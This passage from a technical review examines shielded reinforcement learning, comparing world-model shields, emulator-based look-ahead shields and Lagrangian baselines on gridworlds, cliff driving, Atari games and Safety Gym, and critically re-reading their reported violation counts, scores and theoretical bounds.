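| | Test violations | 0.30 (0.76) | 2.25 (1.60) | 0 | 13.43 (19.25) |
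| | Training violations | 1,262 (172) | 2,306 (833) | 0 | 16,455 (1,435) |
| Generated grids | Test reward | 8,084 (2,221) | 6,825 (1,427) | 1,938 (3,552) | −1,588 (2,051) |
| | Test violations | 4.50 (3.59) | 33.7 (16.28) | 0 | 19.60 (13.83) |
| | Training violations | 14,018 (1,852) | 15,309 (4,686) | 0 | 18,705 (3,756) |
| Cliff, sticking 0.1 | Test reward | 8.57 (2.96) | 10.76 (3.29) | 10.50 (3.28) | 7.56 (2.86) |
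| | Test violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 (1.91) |
| | Training violations | 58.2 (9.60) | 90.0 (9.10) | 24.0 (13.02) | 973.0 (357.7) |
| Cliff, sticking 0.5 | Test reward | 8.10 (4.99) | 6.63 (8.07) | 7.10 (9.52) | 6.44 (3.00) |
| | Test violations | 0.18 (0.84) | 0.54 (1.53) | 0.22 (1.18) | 0.48 (1.24) |
| | Training violations | 91.8 (16.85) | 157.6 (18.4) | 80.4 (17.43) | 3,126 (2,823) |

The standard deviations for test violations must describe the spread between episodes, because the one reported with a mean of 0.30 is above 0.67, the most that five non-negative averages with that mean could have. So they don't show whether another five seeds would give the same ranking. The standard deviations for training violations describe the spread between seeds, because each agent has only one training-violation total.

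### Larger gains in testing than in training

On both the fixed and the generated grids, the shielded agent had about 87% fewer test violations than unshielded Dreamer. It had 45% fewer training violations on the fixed grid and 8% fewer on the generated ones. The 8% difference is 1,291 violations, which is small next to the unshielded agent's standard deviation of 4,686, so with five seeds it may be due to chance.

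The main reason for the gap is that the classifier needs examples of violations before it can recognize them. He and colleagues call these violations a necessary sacrifice unless the model can train beforehand. On the grids, their schedule also leaves the agent unprotected for the first 5,000 steps. By the time of the test, the model has learned from all the earlier violations. At its final rate of 4.50 violations per episode, the shielded agent on the generated grids would need about 3,100 test episodes to commit as many violations as it did in training.

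The exact-model shield needs no such experience, and it had no violations on either grid. The task suits it well, since moves always succeed and the agent can always avoid a red square by standing still. But its reward on the generated grids was only 1,938, less than a third of the unshielded agent's. He and colleagues compared the futures that each agent's world model predicted from the same starting image, and the predictions were worse for the agent with the exact shield than for the one with the learned shield. They suggest that an agent that never enters a red square has trouble representing one. Dreamer's policy learns inside this model, so it may have kept planning routes that the shield then blocked.

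In the cliff-driving task, even the exact-model shield had training violations. Random sticking weakens its check, because it approves an action if at least one safe path follows, and that path may depend on the brakes responding. He et al. also had to round its actions to four fixed values. At each step it examined 1,024 futures, one for every sequence of five actions. With sticking at 0.5, it had 80.4 training violations and the world-model shield had 91.8, a difference smaller than either standard deviation. In the test, the world-model shield did slightly better on both reward and violations, possibly because its model represents randomness directly.

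The best evidence that the world-model shield helps during training comes from the cliff-driving task, where it cut violations by 35% with sticking at 0.1 and by 42% with sticking at 0.5. Both differences exceed three standard deviations. With sticking at 0.1, however, the shielded and unshielded agents both finished without test violations, and the shielded agent earned about 20% less reward.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement on the grids came from the shield. The agent also had the classifier's extra training signal and the punishment, and He and colleagues did not test either without the shield. On the fixed grid, the shielded agent scored about 1,900 points more than unshielded Dreamer. Fewer red squares account for only about 80 of those points, so most of the gain came from reaching more targets. A better world model could explain that. The shielded agent's model predicted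 images of the next ten steps most accurately, and He and colleagues suggest that learning to detect violations may have improved it.

### How much the CPO comparison shows

On the fixed grid, CPO had 16,455 training violations, 13 times as many as the shielded agent, but it also trained for twice as many steps. If its violations came at a steady rate, it had about 6.5 times as many per step. On the generated grids, CPO had more violations in total, but the same adjustment brings it to roughly 9,400, a third fewer than the shielded agent. On the cliff-driving task, CPO's rate is still 3.3 times the shielded agent's with sticking at 0.1 and 6.8 times with sticking at 0.5.

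CPO did not learn the fixed grid at all. It scored −2,925, while an agent that walked back and forth between two safe squares would score −500. CPO's 13.43 violations per episode took about 540 points off its score, so it must also have stood still for over 200 of the 500 steps. One likely cause is the image input. He and colleagues gave CPO the same observation encoder as the Dreamer agents, but Dreamer also trains its encoder to reconstruct the images, which gives it much more to learn from than reward and cost alone.

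Images can't explain the cliff results, because the cliff task has none. There CPO earned rewards close to the shielded agent's, even with five times the training. It still broke its cost limit of 0 at both sticking levels, with 3.40 and 0.48 violations per test episode. (An average above 1 suggests that the count includes every step after the car goes over the edge, so 973 training violations mean far fewer than 973 falls.)

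The cost limits also make the grid comparison uneven. A limit of 5 permits five violations per episode, while the shield aims to prevent them all. CPO exceeded its limit on both grids, whereas unshielded Dreamer, which had no limit, averaged 2.25 on the fixed grid and would have met it. CPO's results therefore reflect how hard these tasks were for a model-free method more than how well constraints work as an alternative to shields. A Lagrangian method built on Dreamer would have been a closer comparison, and Goodall and Belardinelli later included one in their Atari experiments.

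### The schedule

On the fixed grid, He and colleagues compared five agents that used the schedule with five that had the shield on from the start. The agents with the schedule earned consistently more reward over the first 100 episodes. The comparison measured only reward, not violations. Because the schedule works by leaving the agent unprotected, it probably adds violations early on, and the experiment can't show whether a better model makes up for them later.

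The schedule also needs tuning for each task. He et al. used different episode counts for the grid and the cliff, and left comparing schedules to future work.

### Later work

Later papers extend the method to other tasks. Belardinelli's slides for a later talk, also titled *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, list the method's drawbacks. Prediction errors build up over long futures, which restricts the shield to short horizons, and overestimating danger hinders exploration.

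Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, tried to fix these problems. They replaced the random fallback with a trained backup policy, raised the number of predicted futures to 512, and removed the punishment and the schedule. They also added safety critics, networks that estimate the cost beyond the last predicted step. They tested this version on Atari games with one seed. Because they made all these changes at once, the results don't show which ones the original shield needed.

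Removing penalties did not work everywhere, and Goodall and Belardinelli brought them back for Safety Gym in 2024. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents their third version, which changes the safety check to predict what would happen if the backup policy took over after the proposed action. A reckless policy therefore no longer makes a recoverable state look unsafe.

None of these papers uses the original shield as a baseline in its main experiments. He et al. used horizons of 2 and 6 steps for that shield. Goodall and Belardinelli, in their longer 2023 paper, call it "fairly short-sighted" and incorrectly give its horizon as 15 steps, which is the number of predicted steps on which He et al.'s agent trained its policy.

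In both original tasks, the agent observes everything it needs to recognize danger. The red squares are in the image, and the car's distance and speed are the whole observation. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines the same combination of latent predictions and a safety classifier, and finds that it can produce unsafe policies when the latent state lacks information the safety rule depends on.

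## Atari games with safety labels

Atari games are a much harder test for a shield than the two tasks that He and colleagues used. The games differ widely, an episode can last thousands of steps, and nobody has simple equations for what happens next. Researchers run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that wraps an Atari 2600 emulator. The agent sees the screen as an image of 210 × 160 pixels and picks a joystick action. It doesn't see the console's 128 bytes of memory.

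The Atari environment reports the score, which serves as the reward, and the number of lives left. It has no built-in safety rules, so researchers write the safety labels themselves. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues wrote two simple rules for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, rescues divers, dodges or destroys enemies and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. But this result comes from one game, and the shield read its inputs directly from the emulator's state, while the agent learned only from screen images.

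### Forty-three hand-written rules

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 rules for about 30 games. Even for simple rules, they found it hard to work out what the bytes in the console's memory meant, so their labels rely on the lives, the score and the screen.

The life counter is the easiest to use. For the rule "don't lose a life", a state is unsafe if the counter is lower than it was one step earlier. Other rules use the score. In Boxing, the agent must not be knocked out, which happens once the opponent has landed 100 hits. The agent loses points only when it is hit, so the program adds up the lost points and labels the state unsafe when the total reaches 100.

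Some safety rules have to be checked from the screen image. In Assault, the player shoots at alien ships and loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. The life counter also drops when the player is shot, so the program detects overheating by checking for certain colours in certain places on the screen. Giacobbe and Kroening say these pixel labels took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

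The rules vary widely in difficulty, and Giacobbe and Kroening admit that their choice is highly subjective. One Bowling rule treats every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe. The easier rules include those they call shallow, where a safe way out always existed at most 10 frames before the violation. The rule against overheating in Assault is shallow because the agent only has to stop firing. They call a rule minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human's score. The Bowling rule that a throw must hit at least one pin is minimal, but it isn't shallow, because the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses.

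The study tested seven sets of pretrained agents from five algorithms (DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow). Each run of a game began with a different number of idle steps, which gave 30 starting points, and everything after that was deterministic. Thirty runs therefore covered every possible outcome for an agent in a game, and the agent satisfied a rule only if none of those runs contained an unsafe state.

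This gave 301 combinations of rule and agent, and the agents satisfied the rule in 72 of them, or 24%. All seven agents broke 24 of the 43 rules, including the one against overheating in Assault, and only four rules were satisfied by all seven. In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. This is partly because a single bad frame makes a run unsafe, so an agent that loses one life in a five-minute game does no better than one that loses them all.

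Agents that earned more reward were generally safer, with a correlation of 0.69 between an agent's reward and its share of safe runs. But no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%.

### The emulator as a shield

Giacobbe and Kroening then used the emulator to build Bounded Prescience Shielding, which served as the exact-model shield in the gridworld and cliff-driving experiments. At each step, the shield runs the agent's policy a few steps ahead in the emulator. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent takes its chosen action. Otherwise the shield rolls the emulator back and searches for other paths, storing the unsafe ones to avoid rechecking them at the next step. It then picks the action that the agent rates highest among those that begin at least one safe path. If no safe path exists, the agent takes its original action.

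The researchers added this shield, with a look-ahead horizon of five steps, to trained DQN and IQN agents and reran them from the same 30 starting points. Without further training, both agents satisfied every shallow rule in every run. A three-step horizon was enough for the rules they considered simple. The shield also fixed violations of some harder rules, mostly where the agent had already been safe in most of its runs.

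For 26 of the 43 rules, no run of the DQN agent was safe with or without the shield, and the same was true of 21 rules for the IQN agent. The shield's predictions were perfect, but it could not enforce these rules because the predictions covered only five steps.

A longer horizon would help, but the number of paths to check grows exponentially. With 18 actions, the worst case rises from 1.9 million paths at five steps to 34 million at six and 3.6 trillion at ten. The program usually checks far fewer, since the agent's own plan is often safe and the search can stop there. The Bowling rule, however, would require a horizon of hundreds of frames.

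The shield raised the agents' rewards only marginally on average. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest this may be one reason ordinary training leaves the violations in place, since an agent that learns only from the score gains little by removing them. Their experiments used agents that had already finished training, so they don't measure how many violations a shield prevents during training.

### Predicting the futures instead

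Goodall and Belardinelli kept the labels but replaced the emulator with a world model, which made it practical to run the shield during training. They call the method approximate model-based shielding. Their first version, published in April 2023, used the world model DreamerV2. A fuller version, published in August 2023 and described below, used its successor, DreamerV3.

Goodall and Belardinelli added a network to DreamerV3 that predicts the cost of each state, trained to output 0 for a safe state and 10 for a violation. They also trained a backup policy on the predicted futures, and it ignores the game score.

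For each proposed action, the world model predicts 512 futures of 15 steps, in which the agent keeps following its own policy. The program adds up the predicted costs along each future, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step.

Two safety critics then estimate the discounted cost beyond those 15 steps. The shield uses the lower of the two estimates because such critics tend to overestimate, which would make the shield too cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli treat a violation as the end of the episode when training the critics, so the discounted cost being estimated cannot exceed 10, the cost of one violation.

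A future counts as safe if its total cost is below 0.997^29 × 10, or about 9.17, which is the cost of a violation on step 30. Earlier violations have higher costs, so a future with a definite violation on any of the next 30 steps (about two seconds of play) counts as unsafe.

Predicting a numeric cost instead of a yes-or-no label lets the model spread its uncertainty across steps. If a crash is likely on one of two neighbouring steps but it is unclear which, the model can predict a cost of 5 for each. The sum is just under 10, so the predicted future still counts as unsafe.

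The critics are less sensitive. A critic estimates an average, so if 80% of the possible continuations from a state end in a violation, its estimate there is at most 8. That is below 9.17, so the shield counts the whole future as safe. Even with a perfect critic, the shield would count a future as unsafe only when a later violation was more than 90% likely. This is enough for the robot on the conveyor belt, which is certain to end up in the acid, but it would miss many dangers that involve chance. The August experiments don't include a version without the critics, so we can't tell from them how much the extra 15 steps helped.

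### 507 safe futures out of 512

The shield accepts the proposed action if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε. The tolerance Δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation within the horizon, and ε allows for errors in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.09, which makes the required share 0.99. At least 507 of the 512 futures must therefore be safe. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

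This test is much stricter than a 10% tolerance suggests. With a perfect world model, an action that leads to a violation in 1% of futures passes about 59% of the time, one with a 2% risk passes only about 6% of the time, and one with a 10% risk almost never passes. The gap between 1% and 10% allows for errors in the model.

In their April paper, Goodall and Belardinelli discuss subtracting ε instead of adding it, so that the shield accepts any action with a share of at least 0.81, or 415 of 512 futures. The shield would then rarely block an action that meets the tolerance, but it would let through some that don't. They chose to add ε, which is the more cautious rule.

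Can the test be trusted? If the futures came from the true dynamics, the chance δ that the estimate is off by more than ε would be at most

2 × exp(−2 × m × ε²),

where m is the number of futures. With 512 futures and ε = 0.09, this is 0.0005. The April paper gives only this bound and leaves the learned model to future work.

The August paper adds Theorem 2, which covers futures from a learned model. It needs m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ), and solving for δ gives

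δ = 2 × exp(−512 × 0.09² / 2) ≈ 0.25.

Under Theorem 2, the estimate could be wrong by more than 0.09 in up to a quarter of checks. This is an upper bound, so the actual share could be far lower. The paper's list of settings gives δ as 0.01 and refers to a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. Dropping the underestimates from Theorem 2 halves its bound to about 0.13, still well above 0.01. Reaching 0.01 with this one-sided bound would take about 1,140 futures.

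Theorem 2 also requires the model's next-step error in every state to be at most ε divided by the horizon, or 0.09 / 30 = 0.003. The error is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the true and predicted probability of any event. If an enemy has a 2% chance of appearing and the model predicts 1%, the gap is 0.01, more than three times the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that this is a strong assumption and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. They also prove that DreamerV3's training objective reduces an upper bound on the error, but the proof doesn't show how small the error becomes, and nobody measured it in these games.

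Even a per-step limit of 0.003 may be too high. The proof allows half of ε, or 0.045, for the model's errors. If the true chance of a violation is 0.003 at every step and the model predicts zero, the true risk over 30 steps is 8.6%, and the model's error of 0.086 uses up nearly all of ε before any sampling error. Keeping the model's error under 0.045 would require a limit of about 0.0015 per step. The theorem also assumes that all 30 steps come from the model, but in practice the critics replace it for half of them.

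The theory therefore offers little assurance about the shield that Goodall and Belardinelli actually ran, so its safety has to be judged from the results.

### Five games, one run each

In August 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five games, using labels from the earlier emulator study. Each agent trained for 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth of the usual amount, and they ran only one seed. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the new one. The shield had the same settings in every game.

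The baseline closest to the shielded agent is DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, which uses the same world model. IQN and Rainbow are model-free and are trained only to maximize the score. The table shows safety violations during training.

| Game | Rule | DreamerV3, no shield | DreamerV3, shield | DreamerV3, Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Don't get hit or overheat | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
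| DoubleDunk | Stay in bounds, clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | – |
| Enduro | Don't crash | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | Don't lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | Surface only with a diver, don't get hit or run out of oxygen | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

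(Rainbow didn't learn to play DoubleDunk.)

The shielded agent had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in all five games. The reduction was 97% in KungFuMaster, 92% in DoubleDunk, 45% in Seaquest, 33% in Assault and 21% in Enduro. With only one run per agent, the two large reductions are much more convincing than the small ones.

Many violations remained. The tolerance allows a 10% chance of a violation within 30 steps, or roughly one violation every 300 steps if violations were isolated and evenly spaced. On average, the shielded agents stayed within that rate in KungFuMaster (one every 914 steps) and Assault (791), but exceeded it in Seaquest (249), DoubleDunk (151) and Enduro (76). These averages suggest that the shield fell well short of the promised level of safety in some games. They don't prove that it failed its own test, because one crash may count on several consecutive steps,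 and the totals include the start of training, when the world model, the critics and the backup policy had learned almost nothing.

The labels also leave out some detail. In Assault, a hit and an overheated gun count toward the same total. Results with the emulator shield had already shown that a few steps of look-ahead easily prevent overheating, while being hit may be harder to avoid. A breakdown of the remaining 12,638 violations by type would have been useful.

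The comparison has no exact-model shield because Goodall and Belardinelli considered the emulator shield too slow to use throughout training. As a result, violations that the world model failed to predict can't be distinguished from those that no 30-step shield could have prevented.

The Lagrangian agent did worse than the shielded one in every game. It had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in three games and more in Enduro and KungFuMaster. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the method may be more sensitive to tuning. They took its penalty settings from the Safety Gym defaults and don't report tuning them for Atari.

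### Enduro

Enduro, a racing game, is the only game where the shielded agent didn't have the fewest violations. It had 132,147, while Rainbow, with no shield and no information about safety, had 108,000 and IQN had 129,012. Rainbow and IQN also scored slightly higher than the shielded agent.

Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation for why unshielded Rainbow had fewer violations than shielded DreamerV3 in Enduro. They suggest that DreamerV3 may suit the game less well than the other two algorithms, and they point out that the shield still improved on plain DreamerV3. That seems fair, but in this run the shield cut DreamerV3's violations by 21%, while using Rainbow instead cut them by 36%. The shield needs a world model, so a researcher can't simply attach it to Rainbow, which limits the method. For someone choosing a system, the number of violations matters more than the improvement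 over one baseline.

### Safety and score in the same direction

The shielded agent's scores are the best it achieved in any single episode of the training run. They look even more impressive than its safety record.

| Game | DreamerV3, no shield | DreamerV3, shield | DreamerV3, Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 | 9,959 | 9,632 |
| DoubleDunk | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
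| Enduro | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 | 2,375 | 2,383 |
| KungFuMaster | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 | 51,600 | 59,500 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 | 34,150 | 1,900 |

An agent's best episode is a poor measure of how well it plays, because one lucky game out of thousands sets the score. An erratic agent can beat a steady one that has a higher average. The best scores don't distinguish the agents in DoubleDunk, where every agent that learned the game reached 24 at least once, or in Enduro, where the scores are within 1% of each other. The shield may have lowered the average return in those games, and the table wouldn't show it.

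The best score can be an unstable measure, as Seaquest shows. The shielded agent's best score there was 30 times that of plain DreamerV3. Four months earlier, Goodall and Belardinelli had tested the DreamerV2 version of their shielded agent on Assault and Seaquest for 40 million frames, again with one seed. In Seaquest, the best score fell from 11,400 without the shield to 7,040 with it, and training violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889. In Assault, the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504, and violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579. They described these results as far from complete.

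Part of the change in Seaquest could come from the rules. The April rule allowed the submarine to surface only if it had a diver and was low on oxygen, if it had six divers, or if it was almost out of oxygen. The August rule required at least one diver at the surface, whatever the oxygen level. But the unshielded agents had no rule to follow, and the older DreamerV2's best score was still more than twice DreamerV3's. A twofold gap in best score between two single runs means little, although a thirtyfold gap is harder to dismiss.

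A shield might raise the score in games such as Seaquest or Assault because an agent that avoids being hit keeps its lives and has more time to collect points. Giacobbe and Kroening had expected their rules to help agents score well. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute their scores to this overlap between safety and reward, which they say may not always exist.

That makes Atari an easy test in one respect. A shield usually lowers return because it forbids actions that the agent would have chosen for the reward, but in these games much of what it forbids is bad play. The results show that a learned shield can help an agent play better when mistakes lose lives, but they are much weaker evidence of how a shield would perform on a task where the fastest route is the dangerous one.

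### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three more recent studies use Atari games, but none repeats the five-game comparison. Seaquest is the only one of the five games that any of them includes, so the 2023 runs are still the evidence to rely on for the other four.

*Guardian* (2025) compares its new method with baselines that include an unprotected agent, a Lagrangian method and a classifier-based shield on Seaquest, MsPacman, Qbert, BankHeist and Hero. The new method had the highest final average score in all five games. That score is the main measure, and it ranks agents by how well they play under their protection, not by how few rules they break.

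Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, return to hand-written models and study what happens when one is wrong. They build their shield from assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must keep. In their example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and one assumption is that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the behaviour of an ordinary shield is undefined.

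In the system built by Georgescu and colleagues, a monitor pauses the agent when it detects a broken assumption. A program then searches for weaker assumptions that fit what has just happened. If no shield can keep the guarantees under those assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees too. It then builds a new shield from the result. They tested this on the mine pump and on a version of Seaquest in which the oxygen runs down at a different rate, and they report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance with the logical rules. However, the rules may have been weakened along the way, so perfect compliance doesn't necessarily mean that the agent kept the original guarantees.

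*RECREG* is the closest thing to a retest of the 2023 results. In it, Goodall and Belardinelli returned to Seaquest in 2026 with DreamerV3 and five seeds, and tested two rules separately. The first is close to the August 2023 rule and says that the submarine must surface only with a diver, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. The second requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

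The deadline depends on when the diver came aboard, which a single screen doesn't show. The world model's internal state already summarizes earlier screens, and the cost predictor learns to extract the relevant history from it.

Goodall and Belardinelli note that the surfacing rule is close to ideal play, so an agent that only maximizes score mostly follows it anyway. The deadline is not tied to the score in this way. The table gives violations per 10,000 steps.

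| Rule | DreamerV3, no shield | DreamerV3, with a shield | DreamerV3, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only with a diver, don't get hit or run out of oxygen | 5.30 | 4.20 | 9.83 |
| Surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver | 17.9 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

With the surfacing rule, the shield had little to do and cut violations by only about a fifth. The Lagrangian agent had almost twice as many violations as plain DreamerV3, similar to its poor result in the 2023 study. With the deadline, the shield cut violations by 89% and the Lagrangian agent cut them by 90%. So a Lagrangian method on the same world model can work on Atari, at least for one rule in one game, and the 2023 results probably made it look worse than it is.

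The new shield earned a higher return than every baseline, including the 2023 shield, under both rules. In the deadline experiment, this was its main advantage over the Lagrangian method, since the two were about equally safe.

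## Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

In the Atari games, the shield mostly blocked bad play, so safety lowered the score little or not at all. In Safety Gym, safety and reward conflict. A simulated robot earns reward for reaching targets. The shortest way to a target often runs through a forbidden zone, so a robot that drives around the zones reaches fewer targets in the same time.

### The tasks

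In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli extended their Atari shield to three Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, whose names include the robot and the difficulty level. The Point is a small vehicle with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The Car has two separately driven wheels and one that rolls freely, so the agent has to coordinate two motors for every manoeuvre. For either robot, an action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1.

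A tall green marker shows the target. When the robot reaches it, the agent earns a reward of 1 and a new marker appears somewhere else. An episode usually lasts 1,000 frames, and the agent tries to reach as many markers as possible. Blue circles on the floor are hazards, whose positions change randomly between episodes. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the only rule is to stay out of the hazards. PointGoal2 has a larger arena with more obstacles, and the robot must also avoid hitting vases.

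A violation doesn't end the episode. Every step inside a hazard counts as another violation, so a robot that takes 20 steps to cross a circular hazard adds 20 to the total. The total therefore depends more on how long the robot spends in hazards than on how many times it enters one. The backup policy also has to get the robot out of hazards. Once the robot is inside one, nearly every predicted future starts with a violation, so the shield keeps the backup policy in control until the robot is out. A poor backup policy takes longer to do this and so adds more violations.

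Safety Gym can give the agent lidar readings, which report the direction of the target even when it is out of view. Goodall and Belardinelli instead gave their agents 64 × 64-pixel colour images, to match earlier work with world models. With these images, the agent has to turn around to find the target and can't see hazards outside the picture. When the robot reverses, the shield depends on what the world model has retained from earlier images.

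### Why the plain shield trained badly

The shield was almost unchanged from Atari, with the same 512 predicted futures, 30-step horizon and thresholds. It could handle continuous actions because it falls back on its backup policy and doesn't have to list alternative actions.

The sampling guarantee needed a new proof for continuous states. It now requires the KL divergence between the true next-state distribution and the world model's prediction to stay within a limit, which is 0.0000045 with the study's settings. If the noise is Gaussian and the model predicts its standard deviation correctly, the predicted mean can be off by at most 0.3% of a standard deviation. Goodall and Belardinelli again call the KL limit a strong assumption, and they did not measure whether DreamerV3 satisfies it.

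The plain version failed during training, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to the conflict described earlier between the shield and the reward-seeking task policy. The way the agent trains probably makes this conflict worse. DreamerV3 improves its task policy using predicted futures that don't include the shield. In these predictions, the robot drives through the hazard and collects its reward, whereas in the simulator the shield stops it at the edge. The policy therefore keeps learning that the forbidden route earns reward. More real experience doesn't correct this, because the model accurately predicts what would happen without the shield.

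### Three ways to penalize the task policy

The remedy was a penalty that gives the task policy some information about safety. *AMBS*, the code repository for the 2023 and 2024 studies, states that the method needs this penalty to work on Safety Gym and offers three versions of it.

An ordinary policy-gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to G, the return that follows it. All three versions change that weight. Write G_C for the predicted cost that follows the action and α for a fixed price. The weights are then

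penalty critic: G − α × G_C

PLPG: r × G − α × G_C

COPT: (1 − W) × G − α × G_C

The penalty critic is a network that estimates G_C, and the penalty coefficient is α = 1. This is a Lagrangian penalty with a fixed multiplier.

PLPG (probabilistic logic policy gradient) also scales the reward part by a factor r. This factor is the probability of staying safe if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy, divided by the same probability averaged over the backup policy's own actions. If the backup policy would stay safe 90% of the time from the current state but only 45% of the time after the proposed action, r is 0.5 and the action gets half the credit for its reward. If the action makes a violation certain, r is 0 and the action gets no credit. The factor assumes that the backup policy takes over after the action, whereas the shield's own check assumes that the task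 policy continues.

The original PLPG looked one step ahead and required a model with known probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli adapted it to longer horizons by replacing the probabilities with exponentials of predicted costs. The replacement is rough. At the study's cost of 10 per violation, an action that raises the chance of a violation from 0 to 50% would have a factor of e^−5, or less than 1%, instead of 50%. (The program also rescales costs, which may soften this.)

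COPT (counter-example guided policy optimization) gives each predicted future a weight W between 0 and 1 that rises with the future's cost. The higher W is, the less reward credit the policy gets from that future. In formal verification, a counter-example is a run of a system that breaks the property under test, and here it is a predicted future that contains a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the method as scaling the gradient of counter-examples to zero, but with their settings the gradient only shrinks. By their formula, a safe future keeps about 72% of its reward credit, a future with one violation (such as a robot clipping the edge of a hazard) keeps about 49%, and a future with five keeps about 2%.

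### Five seeds against a Lagrangian agent

The baseline was DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian penalty, which includes a term that keeps each change in the Lagrange multiplier small. Like LAMBDA (2022) and SafeDreamer (2023), it learns a world model and controls cost with a constraint instead of a shield. LAMBDA optimizes a constrained policy with a Bayesian world model. SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe their baseline as similar to it.

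They trained every agent with five seeds. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals, and violations are totals for the whole run.

| Task | Measure | Lagrangian, no shield | Shield, penalty critic | Shield, COPT | Shield, PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | Return | 19.15 ± 0.92 | 17.32 ± 3.29 | 18.19 ± 1.72 | 17.76 ± 2.18 |
| | Violations | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 10,766 ± 2,877 | 13,937 ± 1,722 |
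| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | Return | 15.78 ± 1.84 | 10.64 ± 2.61 | 9.16 ± 4.07 | 10.30 ± 3.44 |
| | Violations | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 30,839 ± 4,647 | 30,673 ± 1,800 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | Return | 11.23 ± 4.10 | 8.87 ± 2.95 | 5.96 ± 4.15 | 5.86 ± 2.30 |
| | Violations | 28,639 ± 4,644 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 14,500 ± 4,675 | 13,236 ± 3,294 |

All three shielded agents had fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent on every task, with intervals entirely below the Lagrangian agent's. The shielded agent with the penalty critic had 63% fewer violations on PointGoal1, 43% fewer on PointGoal2 and 60% fewer on CarGoal1. This is much stronger evidence than the Atari results, which come from single runs.

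The loss in return differs by task. On PointGoal1, the shielded agents lost between 5% and 10%, and the intervals overlap. On PointGoal2, they lost a third or more, and the intervals don't overlap. However, Goodall and Belardinelli note that no agent seemed to have converged on PointGoal2 after 1.5 million frames and that the shielded ones were still improving. On CarGoal1, the agents with the two newer penalties lost nearly half the return, but all four agents were unstable and their wide intervals overlap.

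The data don't show a clear difference among the three penalties. On every task, the penalty critic has the lowest mean number of violations, but its interval overlaps those of the other two.

The shielded robots still broke the rule often. The shield has the same tolerance as on Atari, which allows roughly one violation every 300 steps. On PointGoal1, the agent with the penalty critic averaged one every 107 frames and the Lagrangian agent about one every 40. The agent with the penalty critic had one every 88 frames on CarGoal1 and every 50 on PointGoal2. As on Atari, these averages don't prove that the shield failed its own test, but a user who set the tolerance at 10% and counted violations over the whole run would find more than expected.

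Goodall and Belardinelli also trained plain DreamerV3 and the plain shield without a penalty, but they report those results only as curves, without totals. They use the curves as evidence that the penalties steadied training. Totals would be more useful for determining what reduced the violations.

### Ten million frames

Because the shielded agents learned more slowly than the baseline, Goodall and Belardinelli also ran PointGoal1 for 10 million frames, again with five seeds. The agent with the penalty critic finished with a return of 16.60 ± 2.23, slightly below its result after one million frames, and they describe it as appearing to diverge. PLPG almost closed the gap in return with the Lagrangian agent, reaching 19.45 ± 1.62 against 19.74 ± 1.43, and COPT reached 18.66 ± 2.15.

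Goodall and Belardinelli report far fewer violations for their agents in all cases. On the long run, the shielded agents had between 17,049 and 19,039 violations, while the Lagrangian agent had 46,153 ± 4,637.

If the ten-million-frame runs began like the one-million-frame runs, the shielded agents committed between half and four-fifths of their violations in the first tenth of training. On the same assumption, they averaged at most about one violation per 1,000 frames over the remaining nine million frames, well below the rate that the tolerance allows, while the Lagrangian agent averaged about 2.4.

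The shield works roughly as intended once its components are trained, but many of the safety violations happen before then. The agent also starts by filling its replay buffer with a few random episodes.

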